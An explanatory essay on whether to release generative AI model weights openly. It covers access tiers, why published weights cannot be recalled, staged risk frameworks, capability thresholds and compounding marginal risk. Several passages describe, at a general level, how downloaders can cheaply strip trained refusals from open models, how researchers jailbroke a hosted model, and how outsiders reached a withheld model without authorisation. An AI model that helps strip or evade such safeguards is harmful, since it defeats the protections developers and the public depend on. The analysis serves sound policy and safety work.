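# Staged Risk Assessment of Generative AI and the Decision to Release Model Weights Openly

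## What open release is and why it cannot be undone

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio, computer code and other material on request. Each runs on a model, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. A developer that has trained a model can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model over the internet, or it can post them for anyone to download. This choice affects safety because a model that helps a company find security flaws in its software may also help a criminal find them, and because nobody can recall the weights once they are public. Some analysts assess the risks in stages, considering present systems, somewhat more capable ones and far more capable ones separately, and draw conclusions from each assessment about which models developers should release.

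### Weights and training

A language model turns the text it receives into numbers, combines them with its weights over many layers of calculation, and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The program that does this is fairly short. The weights hold nearly everything that separates a good model from a useless one, and the largest models have a trillion or more.

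Training starts from random weights. The developer feeds in an enormous body of text, and at each point the model assigns probabilities to the next fragment. An algorithm compares these with the fragment that actually followed, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After a very large number of repetitions, the developer has a base model, which can continue almost any document plausibly but does not yet work well as an assistant. It may answer a question with another question, since questions often come in lists, and it will continue a request for help with a crime about as readily as it continues a recipe.

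In post-training, the developer turns the base model into a product by training it further on a much smaller body of material: sample conversations, answers that people or other models have rated, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. This teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. It also makes the model more capable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, found that gains in capability come increasingly from work that developers do after the initial training.

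Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, while adjusting a finished one can be cheap. Anyone who downloads the weights therefore gets the result of the expensive phase for free and can redo the cheap phase to suit their own purposes. This accounts for much of the appeal of open release and much of the worry about it.

### The range between closed and open

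A model is open-weight when anyone can download its weights, and closed when outsiders can use it only through an interface that the developer controls. People often call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or part of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Meta's Llama models, for example, come without their training code and under a restrictive licence. A fully open-source release includes weights, data and code, with no limits on their use. The distinction matters less for questions of misuse, because the weights are enough to run and modify a model.

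Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. These are a small fraction of the models people publish. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, held more than 200,000 text-generating models in mid-2025. The dispute over open release is mostly about the few that come close in capability to frontier models, the most capable models at a given date.

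Access also comes in degrees. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) credits this idea to a framework by the researcher Irene Solaiman. The most familiar form of access is a hosted interface, such as a chat website or an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. The weights stay on computers the developer controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says the developer can then monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Safeguards here are any measures meant to stop harmful use, including refusals trained into the model, filters, monitoring and account bans.

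Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, used several of these powers within three weeks in June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. It then trained a new filter which, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic restored access to the model on July 1.

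A developer can also restrict a hosted model to vetted partners. Fable 5 has a sibling, Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model but has fewer safeguards, and which Anthropic gave only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that when the government began to relax its controls, it let Mythos 5 return first, to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Restricting access in this way lets a developer offer a model with fewer safeguards because it knows who the users are.

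The next most open form of release is download under licence. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes how developers can restrict downloads on Hugging Face. Often a user need only agree to share a username and an email address, though some developers ask for more information or for acceptance of specific terms. Developers can also limit downloads to approved users. In every case the developer has a list of names and a legal claim, but no technical control over the copies. The legal claim may be of little use. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly forbade.

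Unrestricted download removes even the list of names. The table sets out what remains at each point.

| Form of access | Monitor | Filter | Ban a user | Patch | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted interface | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for all users at once | Yes |
| Hosted, vetted partners only | Yes | Yes, sometimes set looser | Yes | Yes, for all users at once | Yes |
| Download under licence | Only who downloaded | No | Only by refusing the download or going to court | Only for users who choose to update | Only the official download |
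| Unrestricted download | No | No | No | Only for users who choose to update | Only the official download |

The large drop comes between the second row and the third. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the critical boundary slightly further out, where weights become public, and concedes that dividing releases into open and closed is too crude to capture the other ways they vary. A carefully controlled download to a handful of laboratories is surely safer than a public one, but the developer can no longer do anything to the copies in either case, so the added safety comes from who holds them.

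### Why nobody can take the weights back

Model weights are files, which can be copied perfectly at almost no cost. In 2024 Microsoft researchers released a model named WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded the model by then, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Longer notice gives people time to make more copies. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced in 2025 that it would ban models that imitate real people, its users organised an archive. More than 5,000 of the banned models reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

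Taking a model off the big platforms still does some good. Bengio and colleagues judge it a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who will not look for a rehosted copy. It does not stop motivated malicious users, whom a developer of a dangerous model would worry about most.

The second problem is that open release weakens a model's safeguards. Filters, usage monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they do not apply to downloaded copies. Post-training builds refusals into the weights themselves, but people who hold the weights can remove those refusals. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, report that current methods for making a model refuse harmful requests, or forget dangerous knowledge, can often be undone with little effort. They add that the skill required does little to protect the public, because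 one competent team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Ordinary customisation for a harmless purpose can also weaken refusals without the user noticing.

The largest models, however, need expensive hardware to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to come mainly from well-resourced actors. It is also much harder to bring out a capability that a model never acquired than one that post-training has suppressed. Developers can therefore filter hazardous material out of the training data, and Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this resists tampering about ten times better than defences added afterwards. Filtering is still an incomplete defence, because a user can supply the missing information to the finished model.

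Open release also makes a model harder to repair. After Anthropic trained its new filter for Fable 5, the filter applied to every user's next request. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and people who intend harm have the least reason to do so. Companies that have built products on the old version keep its flaws until they update. If Anthropic had posted Fable 5's weights on June 9, an order three days later could have stopped the official download but would not have affected the copies already made.

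A developer can release a closed model's weights at any later date, but, as Tse and colleagues write, "open-weight models cannot be retroactively closed". Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind that statement, makes the GLM models and publishes their weights, so it has no commercial reason to exaggerate the point.

### Closed models get out too

A developer can lose control of a closed model if thieves steal its weights. The theft would resemble an open release of a more capable model, but unplanned and perhaps with none of the precautions. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, so the lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring.

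A developer can lose control of access to a model even while keeping its weights private. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached an earlier version of Mythos, which Anthropic was then withholding from the public, by guessing its online location. Users can also jailbreak a hosted model by wording requests to get past its safeguards. Amazon's researchers did this to Fable 5, and Anthropic says that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

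Capabilities can also spread through a model's ordinary answers when a developer trains another model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

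Jailbreaks, leaked logins, theft and distillation make closed models less different from open ones, but a difference remains. After a jailbreak or a leaked login, the developer can still patch the model, ban users or switch off access. It can do none of these things to a stolen copy, or to an imitation that someone else has made by distillation. The fair comparison is therefore between a certain and permanent loss of control on the day of open release and some chance of losing control later if the model stays closed.

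### The decision

An irreversible release is not necessarily unwise, since publishing a cookbook is irreversible too. Whether a release is unwise depends on what analysts call marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already create. If four shops in a town already sell kitchen knives, a fifth adds almost nothing to the danger of knife injuries.

Anthropic applied this reasoning to the Fable 5 jailbreak. It tested weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same software flaws, which implied that the jailbreak had given attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. One weakness of this reasoning, as Bengio and colleagues point out, is that several releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot. It also requires an agreed baseline, which Zhang notes is often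 hard to establish.

The other difficulty is that nobody knows when AI systems will reach a given capability. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. This uncertainty matters more for open release than for hosting, because a host can revise its decision as the timeline becomes clearer. Published weights stay public while other people connect them to new tools and combine them with newer models.

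For each capable new model, someone has to decide whether, when and through which channel to publish the weights, with an imperfect estimate of the added risk and no reliable date for the arrival of more dangerous capabilities. The developer normally decides first. Governments can intervene, as the US government did in June, though Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on open models work only at the right chokepoints. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face set terms of service and can take models down, but they usually act after someone has uploaded the weights, when other people may already have downloaded them.

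## Sorting AI development into near, middle and long-term stages

A developer that does not know when dangerous capabilities will arrive can still describe the stages AI might pass through on the way to them, judge open release separately for each stage, and act on the judgement for the present one. Some two dozen researchers, many at the University of Oxford, developed this idea in two papers in the spring of 2024. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), released in April, supported open release for the systems of that time and their near successors. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), released in May, extended this support to far more capable systems.

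Both papers were written when the European Union was completing its AI Act, President Biden had recently issued an executive order on AI, and some leading companies were calling for tighter rules. Eiras and colleagues feared that such rules would damage open development, and suspected that market leaders exaggerated its dangers for commercial reasons. For the May paper, they classified 45 language models from 2019 to 2024 and found that the most open ones performed worst. GPT-4 had the highest user ratings in their comparison, but Meta's Llama 3, the best model with downloadable weights, was not far behind.

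The researchers use "open source" to mean a release of everything, including the training data, unless they say otherwise. Some of the benefits they count depend on full release. For instance, outsiders can help settle a copyright dispute if they can inspect the training data. Releasing only the weights loses those benefits without much reducing the risk of misuse, so the papers' conclusions hold somewhat less strongly for open-weight models.

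### What separates the stages

In the near term, people experiment extensively with existing methods, such as the transformer networks behind language models and the diffusion models that generate images. Investment and adoption also grow.

In the middle term, use becomes widespread and developers scale up the same methods. Eiras and colleagues describe a predictable "capability curve", along which more resources and use bring more benefits and risks, but the technology does not radically improve. They expected this stage to bring more models that handle images and sound as well as text, more systems that look up documents before they answer, and more agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

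The long term begins with a technical advance that makes AI dramatically more capable. It might be a new approach that replaces today's neural networks, or a way of learning far more from the same data. In the May paper, the researchers treat this stage as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that performs at a high level on a wide range of cognitive or information tasks. AGI need not have a body. They acknowledge that AGI may never arrive, in which case the middle term would continue.

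Adoption separates the near term from the middle term, and capability separates the middle term from the long term. None of these definitions includes a year, which helps people who are unsure about timelines, because a conclusion about the middle term applies whether that stage lasts two years or twenty.

Someone also has to recognise when a stage has ended. Surveys of businesses and consumers can show that use has become widespread. The start of the long term is harder to recognise because the researchers give no measure of "dramatically greater" capability and define the stage partly by its cause, a technical advance. If developers reached very high capability through several years of ordinary scaling, with no single breakthrough, this would look like the long term based on what the models can do, even though its cause would still place it in the middle term.

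### Assessing the near and middle term

Although the framework has three stages, Eiras and colleagues assess the first two together. In the May paper, they compare open and closed models in four areas: research and innovation; safety and security; equity and access; and broader effects on society. Within each area, they explain one effect at a time and examine what open models add or take away compared with closed ones. The April paper covers much the same content under five headings.

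Affordability is a typical entry, which the researchers counted as a benefit. Open weights are free to download, but an organisation still has to pay for staff and computing power, so the savings go mainly to large organisations with specific needs. The researchers expected companies that host open models for others to bring the price down.

The comparison produced twelve benefits and two drawbacks, with both drawbacks under safety and security. People can modify open models to produce harmful material, and developers cannot withdraw the models or force users to update them. The researchers expected the second problem to ease over time, because attackers would lose interest in old open models as newer closed ones outperformed them. That seems too hopeful, since an attacker who wants to avoid monitoring has a good reason to accept a weaker model.

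Eiras and colleagues list twelve benefits and two drawbacks but do not weight them, and one very large harm could outweigh all the benefits. Their case therefore depends on showing that the harms are small, which is the purpose of their table of threats.

The table divides threats into informational ones, which occur mainly online, and material ones, which require physical goods. The researchers rate the existing safeguards against each threat, and the skills and resources an attacker would need to get past them. They distinguish an attack on one ordinary person from an attack at scale, such as an attempt to swing an election. These are some of their ratings:

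| Threat | Safeguards against large-scale attack | Skills and resources needed, individual target | Skills and resources needed, at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial fraud | Excellent | Low to medium | Very high |
| Cyberattack | Excellent | Medium | Very high |
| Disinformation | Excellent | Low | Very high |
| Deepfakes | Excellent | Low | Very high |
| Nuclear weapon | Excellent | Medium | Very high |
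| Biological weapon | Very good | Medium | Very high |

Another column rates how good an analogy each threat is for the risk from AI, which the researchers explain as whether open models significantly increase that threat. They rate the online threats as "bad" or "poor" analogies.

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, not experimental results, and they have at least two weaknesses. First, the researchers call fraud and cyberattack bad analogies because mature safeguards exist, then count the same safeguards again in the next column. Second, they assume that large-scale harm comes from large, coordinated attacks. By the table's own ratings, an attacker needs little skill to make a deepfake of an ordinary person. Thousands of people doing so separately would cause a great deal of harm, with no coordination for network monitors to detect.

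### The reasoning on cyberattacks and biological weapons

Eiras and colleagues gave two reasons why advanced open models would add little to the risk of cyberattack. One concerned zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker. These exploits are rare and short-lived, and one can be worth more than $100,000, so attackers had a strong incentive to find them with AI. But the researchers argued that models generalise poorly beyond their training data and so are bad at inventing new kinds of attack. They wrote that there was "no evidence to date to suggest it is" possible for AI to discover zero-days at all.

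The other reason concerned variations on known attacks. To use these, an attacker would have to scan many systems at random for any that lacked the relevant update. The researchers argued that existing defences would easily detect such scanning, and that it would probably achieve less than a tailored attack by expert human hackers.

The statement about zero-days no longer holds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes a model that can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them.

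The researchers thought AI even less useful for making biological weapons. An attacker has to buy, ship or obtain specialised materials and do laboratory work, and governments monitor many of these steps. The underlying science is complex and less deterministic than computer code, so it is extremely difficult for AI to predict anything new. They added that most of the useful information is already in textbooks, research papers and websites. They made an exception for AI tools built specifically for biological design, and said the makers of these tools should limit access where possible.

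They also conceded that future progress could change their view of both threats. They proposed incorporating AI into existing international controls on dangerous materials and research. This is sensible, but it works only if the obstacle to making weapons is getting the materials rather than the expertise.

### The verdicts and what they assume

Eiras and colleagues conclude that, in the near and middle term, open release adds only marginally to the risk from closed models and that its benefits are clearly larger. In the April paper, they ask only that developers be free, but not forced, to release models responsibly where it makes economic sense. In the May paper, they go further and recommend that governments regulate harmful uses of AI and leave open development alone. They would not hold developers liable for other people's misuse unless the models encourage it or the developers had reason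 to suspect that their data or models were illegal. They would also keep safety testing and documentation voluntary.

This verdict assumes that defences outside the AI industry hold up, from network security to controls on laboratory supplies. It also assumes that capability does not jump, which is largely true by definition because the researchers place any dramatic gain in capability in the long term. No such gain can therefore count against their verdict on the middle term. The verdict may be correct and still be dangerous to rely on if nobody notices that the middle term has ended.

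The April paper reaches no conclusion about the long term. The May paper calls discussion of that stage "highly speculative" but supports open release there too. Its argument depends on technical alignment, which means getting an AI system to act according to the intentions, values and safety requirements of its creators and providers.

If AGI arrives before anyone knows how to control it, Eiras and colleagues think it would hardly matter whether the system was open or closed, because nobody could contain it. Openness before then can make this outcome less likely by letting more scientists work on alignment and by exposing failures early.

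If technical alignment comes first, the main danger is that one company or government controls an obedient AGI and uses it against everyone else's interests. Open release would give regulators, consumers and rival organisations the same tool, which would help preserve a balance of power. The researchers also hope that open AGI could help societies coordinate and resolve conflicts, but they say this is out of reach given the current state of alignment research.

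Much of the long-term case therefore assumes that researchers have solved a problem that remains open. Even with that problem solved, the case has a large gap, because a system that reliably does what its holder wants would be as useful to a terrorist as to a regulator, and open release would give it to both. Eiras and colleagues mention bioterrorism as a possible route to human extinction, but they never redo their table of threats for AGI, even though attackers might then need very different skills.

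The researchers list eleven less extreme risks of AGI, such as mass unemployment and social manipulation. They class four as common to open and closed systems and seven as worse under closed ones. The list has no category for risks that openness makes worse, so it could not have counted against open release. The researchers say they focus mainly on the near and middle term, and they state in a disclaimer that not all of them agree with every view in the paper. Their long-term verdict deserves much less confidence than their verdict on the near and middle term.

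### Drawing stages by date or by tested capability

Analysts can also divide AI development by date or by what models can do in tests, and each method makes different decisions easier.

| A new stage begins with | Easier to decide | Harder to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Wider adoption, then a technical advance | A general policy for a whole period | Whether the period has ended |
| A date | When to review a policy | What models will be able to do by then |
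| A model reaching a defined capability | Which precautions that model needs | Whether it has reached the capability |

Dates are a poor basis for the release decision, though they suit laws, budgets and review schedules because everyone can agree on when a date has come. A government ban on the open release of frontier models until 2029, for example, would last too long if progress stalled and might end too early if progress sped up.

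Developers of frontier models mostly check for risks at regular intervals. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required it to test its models every three months. The company extended this to six months in 2024, after finding that the shorter interval led its teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. Under the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, since a dangerous model could be released before the next scheduled report.

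The precautions usually depend on capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies and describes a threshold as the point at which a specific capability would pose severe risk and require new precautions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could create new ones.

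Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known types of weapon. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon that might do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

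In defining the higher threshold, Anthropic calls scarce human expertise the primary barrier to developing new weapons, whereas Eiras and colleagues thought the main barriers were materials and equipment. This is perhaps the most important factual disagreement between the two approaches, because a model that supplies expertise changes much less if the main barrier is materials. The main barrier may also differ between known weapons and new ones.

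Thresholds have two advantages for deciding whether to release a model. They apply to individual models, so nobody has to settle whether AGI has arrived. They also treat each danger separately, so a model can be past the threshold for cyberattack but well short of the one for biology. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2025, it noted that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", which counts against any scheme that assigns all of AI to one stage at a time.

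It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic (2026) announced its rewritten policy in February 2026, it admitted that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

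The threshold for AI that automates AI research has been similarly hard to apply. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) says its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. The company then revised the definition in April and again in July. It now considers the threshold crossed if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause.

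One response to this uncertainty is to act before it is resolved. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It tightened security and paused any work on the model that did not meet the new standard. Later that month, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training, which the company attributed both to Astra and to a security incident involving Hugging Face. OpenAI did not conclude until September 1 that Astra had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies some precautions before its models reach their thresholds.

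These policies are harder to satisfy with an open model. At the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that neither ordinary use of the model nor theft of its weights would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer that posts the weights cannot base this argument on filters, monitoring or security against theft, and would have to show that the model is safe no matter who uses it, even after modification. Crossing a threshold mostly means adding safeguards to a hosted model, but for an open model it may mean not releasing the weights at all, so a mistaken test result has more serious consequences whether it overstates or understates the risk.

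## Checking whether separate stage assessments give an accurate picture

Developers can use capability thresholds to judge one model at a time, but much of the public debate over open weights still proceeds in stages, dealing with present systems first and leaving far more capable ones for later. This is reasonable if an assessment of the present stage is accurate even when it ignores later stages. There are good reasons to hope that it is, and at least four reasons to doubt it. Enough has also happened since 2024 to check some of what Eiras and colleagues expected.

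### The case for assessing stages separately

Analysts have far better evidence about present systems than about future ones. They can test today's models, count attacks and survey the businesses that use AI, but they have only arguments and analogies about AGI. If they combine both kinds of evidence in one assessment, the weakest evidence can determine the result.

Suppose an analyst estimates that today's open models cause one unit of harm a year and that a future system could cause a million. The future system adds 100 units to the expected harm if the chance of that outcome is one in 10,000, but only 0.01 if the chance is one in 100 million. Nobody has evidence that would settle which probability is closer to the truth, yet the choice determines whether present harm makes up about 1% of the total or about 99%.

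Keeping the stages apart avoids this and also protects models that nobody seriously considers dangerous. Bengio and colleagues point out that people can adapt open models to minority languages or to specialised work such as medical note-taking, and that these benefits may outweigh the added risk when the models are too weak to be dangerous. A rule written with AGI in mind could remove these benefits without making anyone safer.

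However, leaving a future harm out of the sum affects today's decision just as setting it to zero would. This matters little when the analyst can revise the decision later, but when nobody can reverse it, assuming zero harm is itself a risky guess.

The evidence about present systems also has gaps. In their April paper, Eiras and colleagues concede that standard tests give an incomplete view, partly because models may have seen the questions in training, and that researchers know little about how industry uses AI. They also mention the "rapid and unpredictable evolution of AI capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with their description of the middle term as movement along a predictable curve.

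AI ethics researchers had debated a similar division, between near-term and long-term issues, years earlier. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone observed in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that this contrast conflates four things: how capable the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they are. For example, a cyberattack that uses a model already available for download involves existing capability and immediate effects, but its scale could be uncertain and extreme. Eiras and colleagues define their stages by adoption and capability, but the best argument for separating the stages concerns how certain the effects are. That argument holds only while the less capable systems are also the ones whose effects analysts understand.

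Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, in *Resolving the Battle of Short- vs. Long-Term AI Risks* (2023), urged people to distinguish the evaluation of a risk from the politics around it. They feared that the quarrel between those focused on short-term risks and those focused on long-term risks would leave neither kind under control. Their distinction is useful here because market leaders may well exaggerate long-term risks to burden their competitors, as Eiras and colleagues suspected, and those risks may still be real.

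### Weights outlast their stage

An assessment of the middle term covers only what models can do in that stage, but a downloaded model will still exist in the next one, when people will have better training methods, better tools and stronger models for it to learn from. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai gave an example of how much a model can change with later training.

By June, Z.ai had posted the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and reuse them. In August it announced GLM-5.3, whose weights it also published after a short delay for safety testing. The new model has the same base model as the old one, and according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, "every gain comes from post-training". The card gives these results on tests of hacking skill:

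| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger known bugs (1,507 tasks) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | Exploit flaws (869 tasks) | 29 solved | 105 solved |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Exploit flaws (869 tasks) | 39 solved | 130 solved |
| ExploitBench | Progress through the steps of an attack (41 tasks) | 24.4% | 54.4% |

DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) describes how Z.ai trained the model using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces than before. Z.ai's staff could not build enough workspaces themselves, so AI agents built some. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and then graded the attempts. Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but it did not set out to double the model's skill at exploiting them.

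A test of GLM-5.2 on ExploitGym on the day of its release would have shown it solving about 3% of the tasks in two hours. That result would have been accurate for the model as released, but it would have underestimated what could be done with the weights, because more post-training turned them into a model that solves 12%.

Results also depend on what a user supplies along with the model. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis of the launch by the IT company noze, cites an experiment from the original CyberGym paper in which the same model and agent software succeeded on 3.45% of tasks with the least background information and 17.12% with the most. It also lists reasons for caution about the hacking scores: Z.ai ran the tests itself, triggering a known bug is a different skill from finding a new one, and models on ExploitBench often make progress through a flaw other than the intended one. These are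 fair objections to treating the scores as a measure of real attacks, but they do not easily explain a jump from 29 tasks to 105.

People who favour separate assessment can answer that few downloaders could repeat what Z.ai did, because few have its computing power, staff and training recipe. The model card partly supports this answer, since it lists only three further-trained versions of GLM-5.3 against 37 compressed ones. Outsiders therefore seem mostly to be making the model easier to run. Developers can also imitate a hostile downloader before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that versions it had deliberately trained for harmful uses stayed below its threshold for High capability.

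This kind of test is probably the best remedy available, but it can only use methods that exist on the day of release. In 2025, OpenAI could not have tried a training recipe invented in 2026. Most downloaders have limited skill, but that is less reassuring than it looks because Z.ai itself published the improved version for everyone.

Tse and colleagues, whose group includes Z.ai staff, therefore recommend judging open weights by the most that a well-resourced outsider could get out of them, rather than by how the model behaves as released. They also want developers to retest after any material change to the model's training data, post-training, tools or form of release. Under that rule, GLM-5.3 needs a new assessment even though it shares a base model with GLM-5.2.

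### Small additions accumulate

Experts broadly agreed by early 2025 that analysts should judge open release by its marginal risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) warned that increases in risk from successive releases "can compound over time into substantial increases in total risk".

Increases in risk compound across releases. If each release raises the risk by a fraction *r* over the previous level, then after *n* releases the risk is (1 + *r*)^*n* times its starting level. Suppose a regulator approves any model that raises the risk by no more than 5% over the last one, and developers release twelve models that each raise it by the full 5%. The risk is then about 80% higher than at the start (1.05^12 ≈ 1.80), compared with the 60% that simple addition would give. After fifteen such releases the risk has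 more than doubled, even though every release met the regulator's rule.

The 5% figure is only an illustration, because nobody can measure the risk of a release that precisely. This imprecision makes the problem worse. If the available tests cannot distinguish a 5% increase from none, twelve careful analysts could each honestly report that a release had added no risk.

The problem arises because the baseline moves. Once a model is public, it becomes one of the "existing models" that analysts compare the next one to, so each release makes its successor look safer. A fixed baseline removes this effect. If the regulator also limited the total increase since the first release to 25%, it would reject the fifth model, because that model would bring the total to about 28%.

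Atoosa Kasirzadeh extends the idea to the worst outcomes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). Most discussions of AI catastrophe involve a sudden, decisive event, usually caused by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh describes another route, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken political and economic institutions until an otherwise survivable shock causes a collapse. An analyst who looks for the decisive event in the long term and dismisses the smaller harms one at a time in the near term would miss this route.

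The risk need not accumulate, though, because defences can improve between releases. If they reduce the risk by 2% each time, each release multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029, and twelve releases raise it by about 41%. If they reduce it by 5% each time, the risk ends about 3% below where it started. Later releases may also add less risk than earlier ones, for example because one more model that can write a convincing fraudulent email makes hardly any difference when several public models already can.

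The outcome depends on whether defences keep pace, which an assessment of a single release does not examine. Tse and colleagues account for this in their risk thresholds, so a model that is acceptable in a society with strong defences can be unacceptable in one without them. But it is hard to know how strong the defences are. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most of them work against AI.

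Developers can also answer that someone else would release a similar model anyway. This may be true for each developer individually, but every developer can use it to excuse its own release, and the total still rises. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the combined trend in capabilities should change the threshold for release. A government or an independent body may be better placed to do this, because no single developer is responsible for the whole series.

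### Boundaries that appear only in hindsight

Late 2026 is hard to assign to a stage. AI's methods still fit the middle term. GLM-5.3 is a transformer, the same general kind of network that developers used in 2024, and Z.ai improved it by doing more of what it had done for GLM-5.2. AI's capabilities are harder to place. OpenAI's Astra can find unknown software flaws, a dramatic gain since 2024 by most standards, but no single breakthrough marked the change.

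Historians may eventually agree on which advance began the long term. A plausible candidate is reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 was an early example, and in January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that Bengio and colleagues describe as comparable to o1 on a number of benchmarks. If reasoning models did begin the long term, DeepSeek released the weights of a long-term model when almost everyone thought they were still in the middle term.

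Capabilities also advance at different speeds, even within one model. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 did slightly better than the best closed models on CyberGym but was well behind them on ExploitBench, scoring 54.4% against the leader's 78.0%. Its general knowledge was weaker still. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* ranks it behind older Grok and Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions from many fields. A single label for all of AI hides these differences, which matter a great deal to someone deciding which dangers to prepare for.

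Stages can be useful even if their boundaries are vague. Adulthood, for example, has no clear starting point, so the law sets an age. Analysts could similarly specify in advance a test result that would end the stage for a particular danger. The 2024 framework included no such results, so readers had to work out for themselves when an assessment no longer applied.

Until someone sets such a trigger, checking the premises of a verdict is safer than asking whether its stage has ended. The case for open release in the middle term rested partly on AI being unable to find new flaws. AI now finds them, so that part of the case needs a new argument even if the middle term lasts another decade.

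### Early choices narrow later ones

In *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the division into near-term and long-term camps a mistake and asked for more attention to the connections between them. For open weights, an important connection is that decisions at one stage change which decisions are practical at the next.

This happens partly through norms, because once developers publish weights regularly, their users and competitors expect the next set. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it reported that the model's hacking skill had grown faster than expected, but still promised to release the weights within two weeks. The company may have had good reason to trust its safety testing, but a public promise makes it more awkward to act on a bad test result.

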